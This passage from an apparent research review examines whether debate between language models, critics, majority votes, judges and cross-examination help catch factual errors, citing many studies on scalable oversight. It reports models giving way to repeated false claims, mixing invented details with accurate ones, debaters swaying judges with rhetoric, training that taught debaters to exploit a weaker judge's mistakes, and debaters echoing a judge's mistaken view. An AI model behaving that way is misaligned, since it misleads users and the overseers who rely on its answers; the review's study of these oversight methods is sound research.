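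Supplying a missing value is the closest of these tasks to recalling a fact, because the correct value is not in the table. In 50 questions, debate turned seven right answers wrong and one wrong answer right, though the difference could be due to chance. One critic's checklist included whether a value appeared in the table, and the critic rejected 66.3% of the correct values because they did not. This check can help find faulty cells, but almost any good answer would fail it when the task is to supply a missing value.

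All four models scored worse at writing cleaning steps with debate, by 1.6 to 15.5 points, although none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of Claude's answers changed by more than its average did, in both directions. The number of perfect answers rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but two answers failed completely, compared with none before.

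Transcripts help explain the harm. A critic told to challenge every claim raised an average of 23.5 objections per task, and Claude agreed with 95.3% of them. Only 48.1% of the steps Claude added as a result addressed a real problem in the data. A critic told to check facts raised just 2.9 objections per task. Telling a critic to be aggressive may therefore increase the number of errors it reports without making the answer more accurate.

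Debate also did more harm on easy tasks, as the condition predicts. It lowered Claude's score by 6.3 points on tasks where Claude alone had scored at least 0.95, and raised it by 3.2 points on tasks where Claude alone had scored below 0.60. Some of this pattern would appear even if debate changed answers at random, because a score near 1 has little room to rise.

Parmar and colleagues report that their condition predicted the direction of the effect on every type of task. This support is weaker than it seems because the condition requires a number for the critic's accuracy, and they rated it only as "high" or "low", depending on whether the critic could look up evidence. Claude matched records with 98% accuracy, for example, so a critic would need to be more than 98% accurate to help, and a "high" rating does not show whether it was. In one numerical check, they estimated the critic's accuracy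 from the precision the debate had reached, so the prediction relied on the result. They also found that none of 19 published comparisons of debate with a single model contradicted the condition, but they again used high and low ratings.

A critic that could run code on the table removed the harm. On a larger set of cleaning tasks, Claude scored 0.814 alone, 0.743 with a critic that could only write text, and 0.817 with one that could also run code. When Claude was also told to act only on objections that cited specific evidence in the data, its score rose to 0.867, a statistically significant gain over working alone. Parmar and colleagues argue that the separate critic was essential, because Claude scored only 0.801 when it checked its own steps with the same tool. But the self-checking version didn't have the evidence rule, so the fair comparison is with 0.817, which is 1.6 points higher.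 The measure also doesn't need debate, since a short program could check whether a column exists.

### Right answers turned wrong

Debaters seldom have a source such as a table to check when they answer general-knowledge questions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran consensus-seeking debates in ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. The table shows the results averaged over the ten groups.

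| Questions | Average change after discussion | Groups that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −3.4 points | 10 of 10 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −3.4 points | 7 of 10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.3 points | 4 of 10 |

MMLU includes some mathematics and CommonSenseQA requires some reasoning, so the benchmarks don't cleanly separate facts from mathematics. The weaker models also account for most of the loss of accuracy. A group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage point on each benchmark.

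Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This can happen even if they find good arguments more convincing than bad ones, when most of their initial answers are right. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it gives up 10% of the right ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, it loses eight right answers and gains six. Its accuracy falls even though it is three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

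Wynn and colleagues also found that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. With no way to check a fact, giving in to a majority can be sensible. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make errors independently. If two of them disagree with the third, the two are right with probability

(0.8² × 0.2) / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.8

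A vote would have picked the majority's answer anyway, so the third model's switch to that answer doesn't change the result. Correlated errors make the majority less reliable than this calculation suggests.

Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage models from agreeing for the sake of it by telling them they would receive a payoff for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The models did not give up right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often. Such a prompt gives a model no new information about which answer is right.

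In logic puzzles, by contrast, each debater can check the others' arguments. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, models had to work out which characters in a puzzle always told the truth, which always lied and which might do either. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles solved from 17% to 69%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3% to 36%. Hearing objections may not account for all of the gain, because the models also discussed one character at a time, which gave them more chances to reason than their first attempt did, and a stronger model could break ties.

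Even in these puzzles, models that started a round in a wrong majority often stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right conclusion in 34.4% of such cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its groups. Models that started in a right majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time.

Debate can do damage even when the models are given the right answer. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models of up to 14 billion parameters to mark answers written by two other models as correct or incorrect. The markers had a reference answer to compare with each one, so they did not need to recall the fact. In seven debate set-ups, groups of three markers criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. In all seven, the group scored between 0.69 and 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone. Laddha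 and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict gives the other markers little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

Voting among three of the best markers gained at most 0.06 points over the best single marker. The voting panels used stronger models than most of the debates did, so debate and voting cannot be compared directly from these results. Neither method beat a single good marker by a useful margin.

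### Giving way to repetition

A debater can repeat a claim it cannot support. A study in *Scientific Reports* tested how seven models responded to repeated false statements in a long conversation, according to *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026). GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which the researchers attribute to a lack of training data.

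This is a problem for debates about remembered facts. A critic is most useful on obscure topics, where the author is most likely to be wrong, but the author's weak memory of those topics also makes it least able to reject a false objection. In terms of the condition above, the author's low accuracy leaves more errors to correct, but the critic's accuracy probably falls too.

Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during one conversation. The outcome of a debate with such a model could depend on the round in which the debate stopped. Four of the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected all their errors when they got a second chance, so a wrong reply under pressure does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret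 its often sarcastic answers.

A related study from the Rochester Institute of Technology examined fabrications that a user had encouraged. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that when models invented a reference to Hitler in a film, they often mixed accurate historical details into the made-up scene. A critic that checked only those details would find no errors.

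In both studies the pressure came from a user, and training may make models defer more to users than to other models. The models in the Arizona study are also all much older than the best models of late 2026. But debates between models are similar, because each new round can repeat the same claim. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, models that kept a correct answer through the first round were less able to resist disagreement in the second.

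### Debate compared with a vote

Asking a model several times may work better than asking it once, so a fair test compares debate with a vote that uses the same number of answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effects of debate and voting by treating debate as a series of rounds between the first answers and the final vote, so that with no rounds only the vote remains. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model, discussion does not, on average, change a debater's chance of being right.

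A small example shows how discussion can even make a vote worse. Suppose two of three models have the right answer, and after a discussion each model adopts one of the three answers at random. The expected share of right answers stays at two-thirds. A vote before the discussion would certainly have been right, but afterwards it is right only if at least two models happen to pick the right answer:

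3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) + (2/3)³ = 20/27 ≈ 74%

If only one model had started with the right answer, the same discussion would raise the chance that the vote is right from 0% to 26%. Discussion does better than random exchange only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. A right answer has this advantage when it comes with a valid proof, but not when it is just a date given without support.

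Du and colleagues compared a two-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among six separate answers, so both methods used six answers. They also ran much larger groups. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from ChatGPT-3.5.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| Vote among 6 answers | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, 3 copies and 2 rounds | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
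| Vote among 50 answers | 92.0 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, 10 copies and 2 rounds | 96.0 | 89.0 | 71.0 |

Using more copies greatly improved both methods on arithmetic but improved neither on MMLU. Different copies of one model can make different mistakes in a calculation, and a larger group makes those mistakes easier to outvote. But all the copies learned the same facts, so asking 50 of them instead of six adds little.

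Debate beat voting on MMLU by about four points, and Du and colleagues found leads of similar size with GPT-4 and a small Llama model. The scores had standard errors of three to five points, so each lead is small compared with the uncertainty, but all three favor debate. Debate also used somewhat more computation. On MMLU, the debating copies wrote about 25% more text than the voting ones and had to read one another's answers.

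Later results point the other way. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, discussion lowered accuracy on MMLU even though it used three times as many answers as the vote. In Li and colleagues' larger comparison, a single answer from GPT-4o-mini was more accurate on MMLU than either discussion or a vote. The evidence that discussion improves on a vote for factual questions is therefore weak and inconsistent.

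How a debate ends may also matter. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared debates that ended in a vote with debates in which the models had to refine an answer until they agreed. Requiring agreement did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks, while voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks. This suggests that refining a shared answer can sometimes help with facts, perhaps because one model supplies a fact that another had failed to retrieve. It does not show that debate beats a vote among separate answers, because both methods involved debate.

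Du and colleagues had no voting result for biographies because they knew of no way to take a vote on prose. A program could take such a vote by splitting several separate drafts into individual claims and keeping those that most drafts contain. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the rise from 66.0% to 73.8% came from the discussion.

Debate beat voting most clearly on Parmar and colleagues' tables. When five copies of Claude searched for faulty cells separately and a majority vote decided, F1 was 0.176, slightly below a single copy's 0.191 and far below debate's 0.465. Voting used fewer than half as many tokens as debate (about 12,500 per table, compared with 28,600), but going from three copies to five had not helped, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap. The copies tended to overlook the same cells, and the majority vote discarded errors that only one copy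 had found. In debate, the critic could go back to a particular cell and check the author's claim about it.

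## Whether a judge can tell which debater has the facts right

In competitive debate, a judge decides who is right, so the author of an answer doesn't have to accept an objection. If one debater writes that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and the other writes 1938, the judge has to pick a year. Debate is useful only if a judge who doesn't already know the year can work out from the exchange which debater to believe.

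### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They reason that a false statement has to fit with the facts around it, so a debater who defends one must make further false statements when challenged. The opponent chooses which of these to attack and has to expose only one. A debater who expects the dispute to end at a point the judge can check therefore does better to tell the truth from the start.

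Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the liar claims it shows a dog. The honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, so the liar has to invent something about that area too. Each player may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about its colour. Once the dispute comes down to a single pixel, the honest player reveals it and wins. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when they played the game informally, but they did not test this formally.

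In one experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit and any wrong digit counted as a win for it. In both versions, the judge could trust every pixel it saw.

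### A date has no smaller parts

The debaters cannot break the dispute over Fleming's date into smaller claims for the judge to check, because they disagree only about a single year. A judge who has no source and finds both years plausible has only two confident assertions to compare. If each debater would write the same thing whether or not it was true, the judge will be right half the time.

A date does have connections to other facts, such as the publication of Fleming's finding in 1929. If the honest debater raises this, the liar has to deny the publication date as well, and the judge faces a second bare date. This helps only if the judge knows one of the connected facts. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of knowing each of them, independently. The chance of knowing at least one of k facts is

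1 − 0.9<sup>k</sup>

which is 10% for one fact, 41% for five and 65% for ten. A persistent debater might therefore expose a lie about a famous discovery. With an obscure one, there are fewer connected facts to raise, and both the debater and the judge are less likely to know them.

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question cannot be settled and can justify this. For a date given without a source, such an admission may be the most accurate outcome. In most of the experiments below, judges had to choose one of two answers, although in some they also reported how confident they were.

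Belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, can also mislead a judge. A judge who is sure that penicillin dates from 1938 may reject evidence against that date. Irving and colleagues warn of this bias and suggest several remedies, including a majority vote among judges.

### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments avoided the problem of bare assertions by giving debaters a text that the judge could not read in full. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used multiple-choice questions about long passages. People who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not help them. The same group added a round of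 counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People again acted as debaters and judges, but the debaters could show the judge excerpts from the hidden passage, and the judge could question them over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the right answer in half the cases.

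In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage hidden from the judges, and a program marked quotations that matched the passage. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the passage. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% with neither. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

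A verified quotation, like a pixel in the photograph game, is evidence that a liar cannot forge. But the debaters also found relevant passages for a judge who could not look for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in such experiments shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from testing claims.

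Kenton and colleagues' *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with models as debaters and judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend a randomly assigned answer. On tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, however, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

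Debate has produced larger gains with newer models on tasks where the judge can check the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's score, which averages F1 for spotting correct solutions and F1 for spotting incorrect ones. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

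| Debaters and judge | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

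The last two changes could be due to chance, and the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

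Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But the second condition matters for factual disputes, because even a careful judge cannot check a remembered date the way it can work through a piece of code or compare a rule with a puzzle.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset of claims labeled true or false based on scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospitalized patients. GPT-4o screened the claims for ones that a non-expert could believe to be either true or false, and the researchers made the final choice.

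Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them. For comparison, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was right about half the time.

The debaters could cite sources, but the judges had no access to them. For each claim, the researchers collected web pages that supported the true answer and others that supported the false one, so a citation did not show that a debater was right. GPT-4o had also expanded the short search extracts into longer passages for the debaters, so some cited material may not have been on the original pages.

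The human judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
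| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The abstract's figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores with debate and with the adviser, and about half of it arose because the adviser made them less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptics, 4.7 points, could be due to chance.

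How well debate compares with a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The published counts imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. If an adviser were right on a share p of the claims, and equally persuasive, judges would be right with probability

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches debate's 70.1% when p is about 0.70. Debate would therefore beat an adviser that was wrong on more than about 30% of the claims, but not a more reliable one. Rahman and colleagues did not test an adviser that could argue for whichever answer it thought was right.

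The design of the experiment may also have favoured debate. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, although their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the full group's.

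Debate also made the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.272 before the debates and 0.231 after them, which is only slightly better than always claiming 50%. After hearing the single adviser, they scored 0.335.

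Models judged about as accurately as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. When GPT-4o took on the backgrounds and beliefs of the human judges, it reached 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the judge's profile. But GPT-4o was judging copies of itself on a subject that its training data probably covered heavily, so these scores may reflect what it already knew as much as the debate.

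Judges mostly had to weigh one set of citations against another, because the debates did not usually narrow to one checkable point. Two models that labelled the debaters' methods of persuasion agreed that debaters had used conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, but had pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7–8%.

### Debaters without sources

The human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* come closer to testing bare facts, because the debaters had no privileged source. The 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, each participant read one debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. Accuracy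 in this condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who heard a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that people could identify the truth. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group started below 50%. If the debate had only made everyone unsure enough to guess, accuracy would have risen to 50%, and that would account for more than half of the gain. The percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 people, and a group that small isn't enough to distinguish 57.6% from guessing.

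The rules may also have made the lies easier to spot, because each debater had to stay consistent with a broad position on its topic. For instance, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft might also have to maintain that such aircraft had never existed. A judge who has heard of Concorde can reject that claim without knowing anything about the policy, whereas a lie about the policy alone would be harder to catch.

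Group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled people's verdicts after the debates and gave more weight to confident judges. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Confidence was somewhat informative. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

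Models acting as judges started with much more knowledge than the people did. The table gives the models' accuracy when they were not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

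Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma was the weakest judge in the table and needed the most help, but it did no better than chance after reading the arguments. The strongest models of late 2026 might abandon correct answers less often, but they would also be stronger debaters, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on obscure facts.

### When rhetoric changes and the evidence does not

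A debater can also try to win by influencing how the judge interprets the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one of 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters could use any fact in the story but were told not to invent any. The judges had not read the story.

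In 64 of the debates, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a known bias in human judgement, equally often for the true and the false accusation. The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the evidence in the story was the same. Estimated effects for the four biases studied ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest estimate came from a version that also gave the rewritten side an extra supporting reason, so that effect may not be purely rhetorical.

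The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first tested each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in the intended direction and none changed in the opposite direction. Training could similarly favor rhetoric that sways judges, however, because it rewards debaters for winning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 study in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

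Only 30% of Liu and colleagues' participants correctly identified which side had the rewritten speeches. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the rhetoric may have made them less likely to be persuaded by it. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Participants were right only about half the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each story had a fixed speaking order, so the difference could also mean that two of the stories were easier. Participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on something else, such as motive.

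The debaters in this study agreed on the facts but disagreed about what they meant. In a dispute over a date, the judge has less reliable information because one of the stated dates is false. Rhetoric might therefore matter more in factual disputes, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Confidence and belief as signals

A judge without a source could trust the debater that seems more certain. This would work if models were more confident when they were right, but debate seems to raise their confidence whatever happens. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. One might expect a well-calibrated debater to adjust its confidence to the strength of the opposition before each debate and after each round.

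On average, the models' private estimates of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing speeches.

Prasad and Nguyen measured how confident debaters were of winning. The two debaters' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%, but in 61.7% of these debates both estimates were above 75% by the end. Models that debated copies of themselves, and knew that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, still ended with an average estimate of 57.1%. The study did not measure confidence in being right, and the questions had no factual answers. Even so, if both debaters report high confidence, the judge cannot use it to choose between them.

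Debate could also help a judge if models argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their views several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when they defended the view they had expressed earlier.

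This appears to support Irving and colleagues' claim about lying, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of the simultaneous debates, whichever models were arguing, so its opinion probably decided many of them. If the debaters tended to share that opinion, they would win more often when defending what they believed, even if they argued no better for it. In a factual debate, a debater defending a false belief would have the same advantage if the judge shared that belief.

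When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without knowing what the models believed, it tended to rate the arguments a model made against its own view as clearer and more relevant. A judge that rewarded well-made arguments might therefore favour the debater that did not believe its own case.

Letting debaters choose their side doesn't solve this either. Irving and colleagues' original design allows both debaters to give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. But when Carro and colleagues told models about a judge who disagreed with them, the models often chose to defend the judge's view instead of their own. If the judge had a fact wrong, a debater that did this would repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

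## Questioning a model to find contradictions

A judge who cannot look up Fleming's date can still ask the model that gave the date about related facts. If two of the model's answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, built a test for factual errors on this idea and called it cross-examination. The test needs no outside source, because its only evidence is the model's own answers.

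### How an examination proceeds

One model, the examinee, answers a question in the form of a claim. The examiner, which can be a second copy of the same model, receives the claim and writes questions that might show the claim is wrong. The examinee answers them one at a time and can see its claim and earlier answers. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns. Finally, it must declare the claim correct or incorrect, and any other reply counts as a rejection.

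In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus. The examiner asked a follow-up question about Hymenaeus and then rejected the claim.

The table applies the method to the claim that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, with invented replies from two examinees.

| Question | Examinee with only the discovery date wrong | Examinee with both dates wrong |
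|---|---|---|
| When did Fleming work at St Mary's Hospital? | From 1906 into the 1950s | From 1906 into the 1950s |
| When did he publish the discovery? | 1929 | 1939 |
| When did doctors first inject penicillin into a patient? | 1941 | 1941 |

Fleming can't have published in 1929 what he discovered in 1938, so the examiner has grounds to reject the first examinee's claim. The contradiction doesn't show which year is wrong, but a follow-up question might. The second examinee's answers are consistent with each other, so the examiner accepts the false date.

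Only the question about publication could have exposed the error, because the true answers to the other two questions fit 1938 as well as 1928. To expose an error, the examiner has to find a related fact that conflicts with it, and the examinee has to get that fact right. Questioning can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. If an examinee correctly gave 1928 but wrongly gave 1927 as the publication date, the two answers would contradict each other, and the examiner might reject 1928.

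### Results with the models of 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: LAMA and PopQA, which turn simple facts into questions; TriviaQA; and Natural Questions, which contains queries from real users. ChatGPT examined itself and LLaMA-7B, and GPT-3 examined itself. All three models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

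The table shows how well ChatGPT detected its own false claims when it examined each claim three times and the majority verdict was used. The last column gives the recall from simply asking the model whether it was sure.

| Benchmark | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | Recall of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 17.9% |
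| Natural Questions | 47% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 35.7% |

Cross-examination found far more errors than asking the model if it was sure, with similar precision. It also had higher precision and recall than instructing the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The researchers also tried flagging answers to which GPT-3 had assigned a low probability. On LAMA and TriviaQA, this had higher recall than cross-examination, but about 60% of the answers it flagged were correct.

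The precision figures imply that ChatGPT rejected about 3% of its true claims on LAMA and 15% on PopQA. Precision looks just as good on PopQA because more than half of the claims there were false. Examinations that reached no verdict also led to some rejections. They made up 14.8% of ChatGPT's examinations of itself, and it rejected about a third of all claims, so they could account for roughly two in five rejections.

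Cohen and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to follow-up questions. Without them, GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions was 68.3, compared with 78.0 for the full method. But the full method took a majority vote over three examinations, and the version without follow-ups appears to have used only one. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. By this comparison, follow-ups added between 0.2 and 3.9 points on the four benchmarks, while repeating the examination and voting added between 4 and 10.

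The examiners also caught lies more often than mistakes. As examiner, ChatGPT rejected 87–99% of the false answers that the researchers had instructed it to make up, compared with 76–84% of the errors it had made unprompted. Some of the lies were absurd, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica. As with the errors that Claude planted in Song's test, the model may also have been able to give the right answers.

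*LM vs LM* does not compare cross-examination with asking the same question again, which would be the fairest test of whether related questions help. ChatGPT asked itself an average of seven questions per examination, so three examinations used about 21 answers. In about 60% of the examinations that the researchers read, the examiner had reworded the original claim as a question, which is a way of asking the same question again.

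### Why guesses vary

Cross-examination assumes that a model will answer consistently if it has learned a fact, but that its answers will vary if it is guessing. Du and colleagues' debates relied on a similar assumption when copies of a model dropped facts they disagreed about.

Suppose a model repeats a wrong answer with probability r each time someone asks the question in a new session. The chance that k further answers all agree with it is

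r<sup>k</sup>

If each further answer has a 30% chance of repeating the error (r = 0.3), five further answers would all repeat it only 0.2% of the time. With r = 0.98, they would do so 90% of the time. Repeating the question therefore exposes most guesses, but few of the wrong answers that a model gives nearly every time.

Several methods check for agreement without an examiner. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of them, SelfCheckGPT, which first generates a main answer with randomness turned off. It then samples more answers with randomness on and compares each sentence of the main answer with them. A sentence that the samples contradict gets a high suspicion score.

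Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group i, a simple version of the score is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

If a model dated Fleming's discovery to 1928 four times, 1929 three times and 1938 three times, H would be about 1.09. If it wrongly answered 1938 all ten times, H would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

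Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. They designed it to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and note that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data.

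Right answers are not always stable either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) asked 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats. On a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer to about 60% of the questions when the options were reordered, but its accuracy stayed near 35%. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses. The four detection methods that Ganesh and colleagues tried were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones.

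A model may also abandon a stable right answer during a debate. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt included misleading context, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In further tests, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of facts for which Qwen3 knew related facts best, and by 28.8 points on the 35% for which it knew them worst. This gives some support to asking about related facts, but Xu and colleagues tested only questions that the model had originally got right.

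### False answers that stay the same

Cohen and colleagues found the main weakness of their method by reading 96 examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suggest that the model had learned a consistent set of false statements.

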